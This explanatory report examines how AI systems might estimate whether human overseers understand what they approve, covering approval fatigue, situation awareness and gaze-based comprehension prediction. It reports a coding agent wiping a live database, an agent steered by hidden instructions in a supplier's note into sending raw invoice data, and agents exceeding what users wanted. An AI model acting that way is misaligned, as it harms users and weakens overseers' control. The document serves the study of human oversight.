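# Teaching AI systems to estimate whether their overseers understand a situation

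## What does it mean to estimate whether an overseer understands?

Many AI systems have an overseer, a person who can approve, correct, rate or stop what they do. The overseer might be a developer reviewing an agent's code or an annotator picking the better of two answers during training. Overseers can do all of this without understanding the work, and a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not they understood. An AI system might therefore try to estimate, case by case, whether its overseer understands, and act differently when the overseer probably doesn't.

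Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, has written a migration for an online shop's database. A migration is a file of commands that changes a database's structure. This one adds a currency column to the orders table, fills it in for forty million existing rows, forbids empty values in it, and deletes an old column that held the delivery region. The agent posts a short summary, reports that all tests pass, and asks a developer for approval. She reads for a minute and approves, but it's unclear whether she understood what she approved.

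### Understanding by whom, of what, and for what

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) define a person's understanding as "a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject", one that supports reasoning and revision. They say that how much is sufficient depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose.

The recipient matters because the shop's database administrator and its head of finance could each understand the migration well enough for their jobs while knowing quite different things about it. The object could be the commands themselves, their effect on the running shop, or the agent's reasons for choosing them. Our developer mostly needs to understand the effect. She doesn't need a theory of how the model arrived at its commands. Zhu and colleagues similarly hold that people can understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model that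 helped explain it. The purpose affects how much understanding is needed. Approving the migration on a disposable copy of the database takes very little, because a mistake there does no harm. Approving it on the live database takes more, and repairing it at three in the morning takes still more.

None of this makes the truth relative. If the agent's summary is false, a developer who finds it perfectly satisfying has still misunderstood.

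For oversight, understanding means grasping the situation accurately enough for the decision at hand. Overseers show it by answering questions correctly, making correct predictions and catching errors. But a single correct answer can be a guess or a recitation, and Zhu and colleagues warn against taking one as proof, so a system can only estimate whether an overseer understands. Their paper is conceptual, with two hypothetical cases and no measurements. It helps specify what someone should understand, but it can't determine where "sufficiently" begins for a given migration, so somebody has to decide that.

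### What the developer would need to know

For migrations, database teams have already written down much of what a reviewer should check. GitLab's *Database Review Guidelines*, the rules one software company applies to its own code, cover several of the points below. Others follow from the way PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, carries out such changes. To approve responsibly, the developer should be able to answer roughly these questions:

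- Which database will the commands run against, the live one or a copy?
- What data will disappear, and how could someone get it back? GitLab requires a recovery plan for any data migration that cannot simply run in reverse.
- How many rows will the commands change or delete?
- How long will the table be out of use? According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*, the manual page for these commands, changing a table takes an "ACCESS EXCLUSIVE" lock unless the page notes otherwise. That lock shuts out every other reader and writer. Forbidding empty values normally means scanning the whole table as well. If the migration runs as one all-or-nothing step, the shop may take no orders until the commands have worked through all forty million rows.
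- What else uses the old column? PostgreSQL deletes the column's indexes and constraints along with it. If the agent has added the keyword CASCADE, views that depend on the column go too.
- What would customers notice if something went wrong?

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why it is worth asking which database is involved, even though the question sounds too obvious to ask. Older versions of Prisma, a popular database tool, plan a migration by replaying past changes in a disposable "shadow" database, which the tool wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. If someone enters the live database's address in the shadow field, a command that is only meant to plan a change erases the real data. Madden works for the company behind Prisma and is promoting a new version without this flaw, but he is describing a fault in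 his own firm's product, and the product's documentation also warns about it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records such a case from July 2026, based on the developer's own report. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 passed the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The agent was acting on its own with access the developer had granted, so no one had mistakenly approved the command. But a reviewer would have needed to know about shadow databases to object to it, and nothing in its name (`prisma migrate diff`) suggests deletion.

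### Four things people mistake for understanding

Attention is the easiest thing to confuse with understanding. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own large technology company. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted to being no judge of Go. Our developer could likewise read the migration twice, word by word, and not know that one of its commands locks the table.

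An overseer can also feel confident without understanding the situation. Suppose the agent's tests all passed on a practice database with two hundred rows, where the lock lasts a few milliseconds, and the developer feels sure. Some of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and one gives the same prompt to two agents and trusts the result more when they agree. These are reasonable grounds for some confidence, but two agents can miss the same problem, and tests on a small database can't reveal a delay that only appears at forty million rows.

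General expertise misleads in a different way, since a developer can know databases well without knowing this one. Someone with fifteen years' experience may never have heard of the monthly tax report that reads the delivery region, while the junior colleague who wrote that report last spring would spot the problem at once. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees had programmed for seven years or more, yet one member of the group said of unfamiliar software libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model."

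Approval is probably the weakest of these kinds of evidence. One interviewee looks at the agent's plan and the end result and ignores what happens in between. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts. When nearly everyone approves nearly everything, an approval carries little information about the person who gave it. A good outcome adds less than one would hope, because a sound migration ends the same way whether or not the developer who approved it understood it. A refusal doesn't prove understanding either, since developers may refuse just because they are nervous.

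Interviews can show that developers rely on these substitutes, but not how often the substitutes fail, because nobody tested what the 17 interviewees actually understood. One interviewee argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the test cases and the tests captured everything the product should do. That may be right, but someone would then have to understand the tests instead of the code, and know that they cover a locked table and a broken tax report.

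### Three levels of situation awareness

Research on pilots and other operators makes finer distinctions about what a person has understood. In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) quotes this definition and adds that Endsley meant a state of knowledge, not the process of acquiring it.

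At level 1, the developer sees that the last command deletes a column and that the connection is to the live database. At level 2, she understands that the tax report depends on that column and that the lock will block customers. At level 3, she foresees that the checkout will freeze if the migration runs at noon and that the report will fail at the end of the month. Asking her which column the migration deletes would test level 1, but not whether she foresees the freeze.

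*Understanding communications in medical emergency situations* (2019) criticizes the model for describing its three processes only in general terms, without making them measurable, and for treating them as a sequence, although people begin to comprehend with the first thing they perceive. *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (2021) reads the levels as ascending degrees of awareness rather than steps in time, which is a fair answer to the objection about sequence. The objection about measurement is harder to dismiss, because anyone who wants to estimate awareness must first decide what counts as evidence of it.

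Awareness also doesn't guarantee good judgement. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) points out that operators sometimes make bad decisions even when they understand the situation very well. Our developer might foresee the freeze and approve anyway because of a deadline, which even a perfect estimate of her understanding would not predict.

The levels apply fairly well to code review, but the time pressure is different. A pilot has to keep up with a situation that changes by the second, while a developer reviewing a migration can look things up, and nothing happens until someone runs it. Signals used to detect that a pilot is falling behind may therefore mean little when a developer is just reading slowly.

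### Why scalable oversight makes this worth estimating

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes the classical form of oversight as asking whether training makes a system match human judgements, or whether the system does its tasks accurately. When human judgement is the standard, its quality depends on how well the overseer understands the work. For example, an annotator who rates a migration highly because the summary reads well is teaching the system to write good summaries rather than to carry out migrations well.

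At least for now, work is more often hard to judge because there is too much of it than because it is too subtle for any person to follow. Our developer could fully understand this migration in an afternoon, but the agent may produce twenty changes that day, and she can't spend an afternoon on each. She will understand some changes well, because she looked at them closely or already knew the code, and others poorly. A system that could tell which changes she understood well could identify where an extra half hour of her time, or someone else's, would help most.

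Overseers also need understanding for their oversight to be more than a formality. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. They argue that to intervene, people need both enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Taking over from a failing system also requires situation awareness. Similarly, *Don't blame me* (2026) holds a person morally responsible only if they caused the outcome and understood the context of the decision well enough. By that standard, it is hard to blame our developer when the checkout freezes if she understood nothing.

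One response is to stop asking the person for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic did this for most routine actions in Claude Code, replacing user prompts with an automated check as the default on several plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a migration on a live shop is such a change.

### Signal, estimate, action

An AI system that takes its overseer's understanding into account needs a signal, a comprehension estimate and a trigger. The signal is something the system can observe, such as how long the developer had the migration open, where she looked, how she answered a question about it, how sure she says she is, or which parts of the code she wrote herself. The comprehension estimate is the probability, based on the signal, that she understands the migration well enough to approve it. It might come from statistics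 on past reviews, a language model's guess, or a formal model of what she believes. The trigger is a rule for acting on the estimate, such as not proceeding on her approval alone when the estimate is below 60%.

The agent can instead slow down or escalate. Slowing down means delaying, taking smaller steps or explaining more. For example, the agent could run the migration on a copy first and show her how long the lock lasted. Escalating means passing the decision to a better placed reviewer, here the database administrator. Deferring means leaving a decision to a person, which the agent already did when it asked for approval. Deferring to someone who doesn't understand the decision gains little, which is why the agent should estimate whether she understands.

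The system can fail at any one of these jobs while doing the others well. It may accurately record that she spent forty seconds on the page but wrongly infer that she was careless, when she needed little time because she had designed the table herself. Or it may estimate her understanding correctly and respond with three more paragraphs of explanation that she has no time to read. An estimate also goes out of date. If the agent rewrites the migration after lunch, the morning's estimate no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues propose that any record of a person's understanding state its scope, evidence, date and uncertainty, and never serve as a universal credential.

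### How good is the estimate?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, the system might estimate an 80% chance that the developers understood each of 100 migrations they approved. If they understood about 80 of them, the system is well calibrated at that level. If they understood only 55, it is badly overconfident about their understanding.

Discrimination is the ability to tell people who understood from people who didn't. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who understood has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose three developers who understood received scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two who didn't received 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs with one developer from each group, five are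 in the right order and one (0.6 against 0.7) is not, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

A system can be well calibrated and still fail to distinguish developers who understand from those who don't, or the reverse. If developers understand 80% of the migrations they approve, a system that always answers "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't help decide whom to ask again. Another system might give 99% to everyone who understood and 95% to everyone who didn't. Its AUROC is 1.0, but a rule that pauses the agent when the estimate is below 60% would never trigger.

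The 80% in that example is a base rate, the share of cases in which the overseer understands, before the system takes any signals into account. The base rate largely determines what share of flags are false. Suppose an estimator flags 80% of the developers who don't understand and wrongly flags 10% of those who do. If 500 of 1,000 approvals are given without understanding, it raises 450 flags, and 400 of them are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are given without understanding, it raises 135 flags, and 40 are right. About 70% of its flags would then interrupt a developer who had understood, and she might reasonably start to ignore them.

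## How often do people approve what they have not understood?

The share of an estimator's flags that are false depends on how often people approve work they haven't understood. The largest relevant study is one Anthropic published in August 2026 with its decision to stop asking Claude Code users for most approvals. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

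Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention after enough prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of it, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

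The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in everyday use doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they push back on some requests, though they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. Many commands never reach a person. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission prompts or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

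Our developer would probably do better than 13.6% with her own shop's database, because the testers weren't working on their own code and nothing they cared about would break. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, which looked better if the testers did badly.

It is also unclear how many of the 910 testers who approved the command failed to understand it. Some hadn't read it but would surely have recognised the danger if asked what it did. The damage to a real database would be the same either way, but the remedy differs. A break or fewer prompts can help someone who has stopped reading, while someone who misjudged the command after reading it needs an explanation, or the decision needs a better placed reviewer.

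*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate. In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only a quarter of 116 respondents said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 93% said they had seen AI solve a problem that they then didn't understand.

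### When the prompt leaves out what matters

Sometimes the prompt shows too little for even a careful expert to understand a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note containing hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the events that make the request unsafe happened several steps earlier.

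The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, some openly and some in this hidden way. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and answered comprehension questions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
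| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more information understood more and approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took about twice as long and rejected slightly more of the harmless ones. It is uncertain whether the last step, which only rearranged the facts, helped. The adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval includes no effect.

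The table gives averages for groups of 20 people, so it can't show whether the volunteers who misunderstood a request were the same ones who approved it, which is the information an estimator would need. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than a developer who sees one unsafe request a month.

Uninformative prompts cause problems outside experiments too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports, and the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

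### Writing code with AI and understanding less of it

A better prompt helps only if the reviewer knows enough to use it, and people may learn less about what they build when they build it with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half of them could use a GPT-4o assistant that would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

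The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which they call 17%, though it is about 15%. The gap is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01), and the AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug.

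How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the gaps may reflect existing differences between the engineers rather than the effect of how they used it.

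In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that GPT-4o was an old model by then and that about half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code. Those objections mostly concern speed, since the people who retyped the code scored as badly on the quiz as those who pasted it. He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by finishing more tasks. That could be true of general skill, but it wouldn't help our developer with the migration she has to approve today.

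Trio is a general tool, while an overseer has to understand a particular piece of work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that kind of understanding. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, and then answered questions about their own code. Students with the agent completed more of the game but understood their code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

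Among the agent users, six who let edits through automatically averaged 0.615 on the comprehension questions, and seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777. Both groups scored below the chatbot users' average. The students who reviewed each file also knew more about web programming beforehand, so their careful review may reflect that knowledge more than it added to their understanding. Review habits can still help an estimator predict understanding, even if they don't cause it.

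AI assistance doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) includes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised participants' scores on a later, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, which fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's engineers.

### Finished work that its owner can't explain

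People who want to understand the work may have to finish less of it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, from designers to data scientists, spend 30 minutes using the same coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a reasonable stand-in. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used for the predictions. A model built this way appears to be at least 90% accurate, but it only reproduces the agent's stand-in and hasn't been tested against who actually left.

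In the seven sessions that ended with the participant understanding the work, the work was on average 23% complete. In the 12 sessions that ended in a finished product, it was on average 74% complete. Two designers handed in work that was 100% complete and then scored zero on questions about it. Fifteen participants produced a working model. Eleven of those models had the circular flaw, and none of the 11 participants who made them noticed it.

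Experts averaged 51% on questions about their own work, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the task to three further agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Anyone judging by professional background alone would have badly overestimated how well these three understood their work. Participants' behaviour was a better guide, as those who led more of the work themselves tended to understand it better (a rank correlation of 0.73). How much they had said they would delegate was a poor predictor of what they did.

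Reading the agent's output wasn't enough either. One designer said she "cannot really pick out issues" but would keep reading. Part of the problem is that people are generally poor reviewers. When the participants later checked a flawed analysis without AI, none noticed that its text misdescribed correlations that were close to zero.

The trade-off between finishing and understanding comes partly from the time limit. The company had used this task in hiring and gave applicants several days for it. With that much time, people might well manage both. Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test, since the study had 20 participants from one company. Still, our developer with twenty changes to review in a day faces time pressure closer to that of the 30-minute version. Some developers make this trade-off knowingly. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026)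 described accepting code because it worked and putting off understanding it, which the researchers call comprehension debt.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design agents makes all of this worse over time, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more plans, commands and text than a person can follow, and keeps asking for approval. The person tires and falls back on quick judgements, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the person's skills fresh. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

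Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. If training counts tired people's approvals as successes, later agents will produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and their overseers will scrutinise them even less.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data fits the claim about fatigue, but it happened within one session, and rest may undo it. Shen and Tamkin found that people failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they already had. For lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on self-reports and on research into other kinds of automation and AI use. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but they don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

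Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a long plan. Approval rates so far show little sign of adaptation. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* was published, and 97% by August 2026. That rise could equally be due to better agents or to less careful users.

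### Leaving routine approvals to automated checks

If people approve nearly everything, automated checks could take over routine approvals. In Anthropic's study, the automated classifier that now reviews commands in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this remedy, recommending automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement so that people can save their attention for decisions that do.

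The 89% applies to obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger correctly but treated something the user said earlier as permission. With misses like these, the migration on the live database would still go to our developer.

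Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that removing routine prompts makes people without software backgrounds review the remaining ones more carefully. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed every action let through 40% of those seven. For another 44 people, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group let through 46% of the seven.

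The comparison isn't a strong test of the remedy. Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so they had little fatigue to relieve. Approving an extra action also doesn't always show a lack of understanding. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the call. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, so they distinguished between the requests to some degree.

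Automated checks would also change which approvals an estimator assesses. Our developer would be left with the harder decisions, which she is less likely to understand well enough. She would give fewer approvals, but a larger share of them would probably be uninformed, so a smaller proportion of an equally accurate estimator's flags would be false.

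## Can understanding be read from workload, eye movements and other bodily signals?

An AI system could watch our developer while she reads the migration, instead of waiting to see whether she approves it. Her pupils widen when she thinks hard, and her eyes may return to a line that confuses her. Researchers have measured such signals for decades in pilots, drivers and readers, often to estimate cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. These signals also carry some information about understanding, but so far too little to judge how well one person understands a particular decision.

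### What each measure records

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire, so it needs no sensor. After a task, people rate it on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. The ratings measure how hard the work felt. A developer who struggled with the migration would probably report a high load, but one who never noticed that it locks the table would not feel any added load from missing that.

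The detection response task measures mental load while a person works. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used a version in which a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person responds by pressing a button attached to their thumb. People press later or miss the vibration when their main task takes more of their attention. If understanding code takes effort, slow presses might be a sign that someone is trying to understand it.

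Eye trackers record where people look and how wide their pupils are. Makowski, Jäger and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Discriminative Model for Identifying Readers and Assessing Text Comprehension* that a reader's eye rests on one spot for 200 to 300 milliseconds on average, then jumps seven to nine characters. On conceptually difficult texts, readers rest longer, make shorter jumps and go back more often. But these effects are small compared with the differences between people. Eye movements are described as "highly idiosyncratic" in the survey *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), so a long pause that signals trouble in one developer could be normal for another. Pupils also react to light, which makes it harder to use their width to measure effort.

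Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers split the signal into frequency bands, whose strength changes with alertness and effort. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much of it the blood absorbs. Active brain regions receive more oxygen-rich blood, so a change in absorption at the front of the head can indicate mental work, though with a delay of several seconds. Both methods might track understanding because connecting several facts often takes effort. However, neither method identifies which facts a person is thinking about, so a developer could produce much the same signal while puzzling over the wrong table.

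### Predicting situation awareness in a flight simulator

To test whether sensor readings can predict understanding, researchers need a direct measure of understanding. For situation awareness, they often use freeze probes, which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter pauses a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator what was happening, what it meant and what would come next. Nobody can pause a real aircraft in flight, so researchers would like to get the same information from sensors.

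*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) reports a study of 31 people, only seven of whom had ever flown an aircraft. (The Endsley here is Tristan, not Mica.) Participants worked on simulated cockpit tasks that NASA designed for people who aren't pilots. They watched dials and warning lights, took over when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and pumped fuel between tanks. The researchers added links between the tasks so that participants had something to comprehend. For example, the autopilot disengaged if both flight computers failed one after the other.

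Participants wore six sensors, which recorded their eye movements, EEG, fNIRS, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The 24-minute session froze twelve times at unpredictable moments. At each freeze participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness:

- A perception question might ask whether a certain pump was on.
- A comprehension question might ask whether a tank's fuel level was rising, which requires knowing the state of every pump connected to it and how they work together.
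- A projection question might ask whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged them over three neighbouring freezes, because six yes-or-no answers give a noisy score. They then fitted linear models that predict the scores from the sensor data. They fitted each model to 80% of the data and used it to predict the scores in the other 20%.

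The researchers judged these predictions mainly by Q², which compares a model's errors on unseen data with those of someone who always guesses the average:

Q² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a model worse than that scores below 0.

| Predicted score | One model using all sensors | A model per sensor, combined | EEG and eye tracking only, combined |
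|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (level 1) | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension (level 2) | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection (level 3) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All levels together | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With one model for all sensors, the overall Q² was 0.36, meaning that squared errors were 36% smaller than those from guessing the average. The typical error was therefore only about a fifth smaller. For comprehension, the model did no better than guessing the average. The sensors did pick up something, though, because when the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the sensor data, Q² fell to about −0.25. None of the 50 shuffled versions did as well as the real one at any level.

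These results may overstate how well a system would work on a new person. Every participant appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the models may have partly learned to recognise people and their usual scores. The shuffled comparison can't rule this out, because shuffling also separates people from their usual scores. The concern is realistic, because Makowski and colleagues' method was excellent at identifying readers from their eye movements, while no method they tried could estimate comprehension accurately. Averaging over neighbouring freezes could also inflate the results, since a test score can share answers with training scores.

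Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough to use during operations and say it is unclear how accurate they would need to be. They also warn against assuming that the same signals would work in other tasks.

### Why comprehension was hardest to predict

The comprehension score of 0.00 depends partly on the method, which used a single model that keeps only a limited set of measurements. When Smith and colleagues built a separate model for each sensor and combined the predictions, the score rose to 0.29, the largest improvement of any level. They suggest that comprehension may involve several processes that no small set of measurements captures, or that its score had the most room to improve.

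Another possible reason is that much of comprehension depends on what people already know. An eye tracker can record that someone looked at a pump, which is most of what it takes to know whether the pump is on, but not whether they remember from training what the pump does to the tank. This explanation is incomplete, because projection requires the same knowledge and was easier to predict than comprehension. Perhaps people have attention to spare for looking ahead only when they are keeping up comfortably, and the sensors pick up how well they are keeping up, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

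Timing makes the problem harder. *Going Deep and Far*, a study of readers, distinguishes between remembering facts in a text and drawing inferences from it, and notes that comprehension can take anywhere from milliseconds to hours. A reader can go back over a sentence in memory without moving their eyes, and a later sentence can change how they understand an earlier one. Our developer might be making coffee, with no sensor recording her, when she realises that the tax report needs the deleted column.

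### Predicting whether a reader will answer correctly

Reading resembles code review more than flying does, because readers set their own pace. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first shared benchmark for predictions from eye movements in reading. One of its tasks is to predict, from a person's eye movements while reading a passage, whether they will correctly answer a question about it. The largest dataset for this task, OneStop, covers 180 adults who read newspaper articles one paragraph at a time and answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph, without looking back. They answered 81% of the questions correctly.

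EyeBench tests a model on new readers of a text it has already seen others read, on new texts read by someone it already has data on, and, in the hardest test, on new readers of new texts. An agent that has worked with our developer for months faces a task like the second test, because it has data on the developer but every migration is different.

In EyeBench's results, the best model on OneStop combined eye movements with the text and reached an AUROC of 0.629 across the three tests. A model that used only the text reached 0.611. A neural network that used only eye movements scored 0.497 and reading speed scored 0.496, both about chance. The reading speed result is evidence against inferring understanding from how long the developer had the page open.

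A model given only the text, with no data about the reader, can still beat chance by learning which questions people tend to miss. As expected, this advantage disappears when the text is new. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, which use English test passages, the text-only model scored 0.671 for new readers but 0.437 for new texts. In its *PoTeC RC* results, which use German textbook passages, the scores were 0.625 and 0.482. When both reader and text were new, the best models that used eye movements reached 0.561 on the English passages and 0.537 on the German ones.

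*Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (Shubi, Meiri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, offers possible reasons why gaze adds so little. The models may use the data poorly, there may be too few wrong answers to learn from, or eye movements may not contain enough information about whether someone understood a particular point. In a more encouraging result, the best gaze model reached a balanced accuracy of 29.4% when predicting which of four answers a reader would choose about a new text, compared with 25.3% for the text-only model and 25% for guessing. Even so, the paper describes the accuracy as "still very far from being relevant for deployment".

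More recent results are not much different. *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) presents a model small enough to run on a laptop in 1.4 milliseconds per passage. It uses the sequence of points where the eye rested and the length and frequency of each word. On OneStop, the model reached an AUROC of 0.554 for new readers, 0.529 for new texts and 0.520 when both were new. The paper gives a range of 0.56 to 0.63 for the best published models, which are far larger and also process the text.

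Suppose a system uses LEXIC's scores, which have an AUROC of 0.554, to flag readers who haven't understood, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 10% of those who have. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it catches only about 14% of the readers who didn't understand. Out of 1,000 answers, 188 of them wrong as in OneStop, it would flag 107, including about 26 of the wrong answers. Flagging 107 answers at random would catch about 20 wrong ones.

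LEXIC's calibration was much easier to improve than its discrimination. Its predicted probabilities were initially off by about 27 percentage points on average, and a standard correction called Platt scaling reduced the error to between 2 and 5 points. But the correction doesn't change how LEXIC ranks readers, so the AUROC stays as low as before.

### Does gaze work better on code?

Code has more visible structure than a newspaper article, so eye movements might reveal more about how people understand it. *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements* (Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka, 2026) analysed recordings of 14 students reading short Java programs. The students had two and a half minutes to answer a question about each program, such as what value a variable has when a certain line runs for the second time.

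Many of the programs contained a for-loop, a block of commands that repeats. Its first line sets a starting value, a condition for continuing and an update to make after each round. On average, students looked at the update and later at the condition in about 43% of attempts that ended in a correct answer and 31% of those that didn't. This difference makes sense because working out how a loop behaves requires connecting those two parts.

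The difficulty of the programs could also explain much of the difference in eye movements. The students tried eight easy programs and eight hard ones. Of the 81 failures, 69 were on hard programs, and of the 119 successes, 84 were on easy ones. Even if difficulty doesn't explain the difference, a pattern found in 43% of one group and 31% of the other can't classify an individual developer with any confidence.

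### Working harder without understanding more

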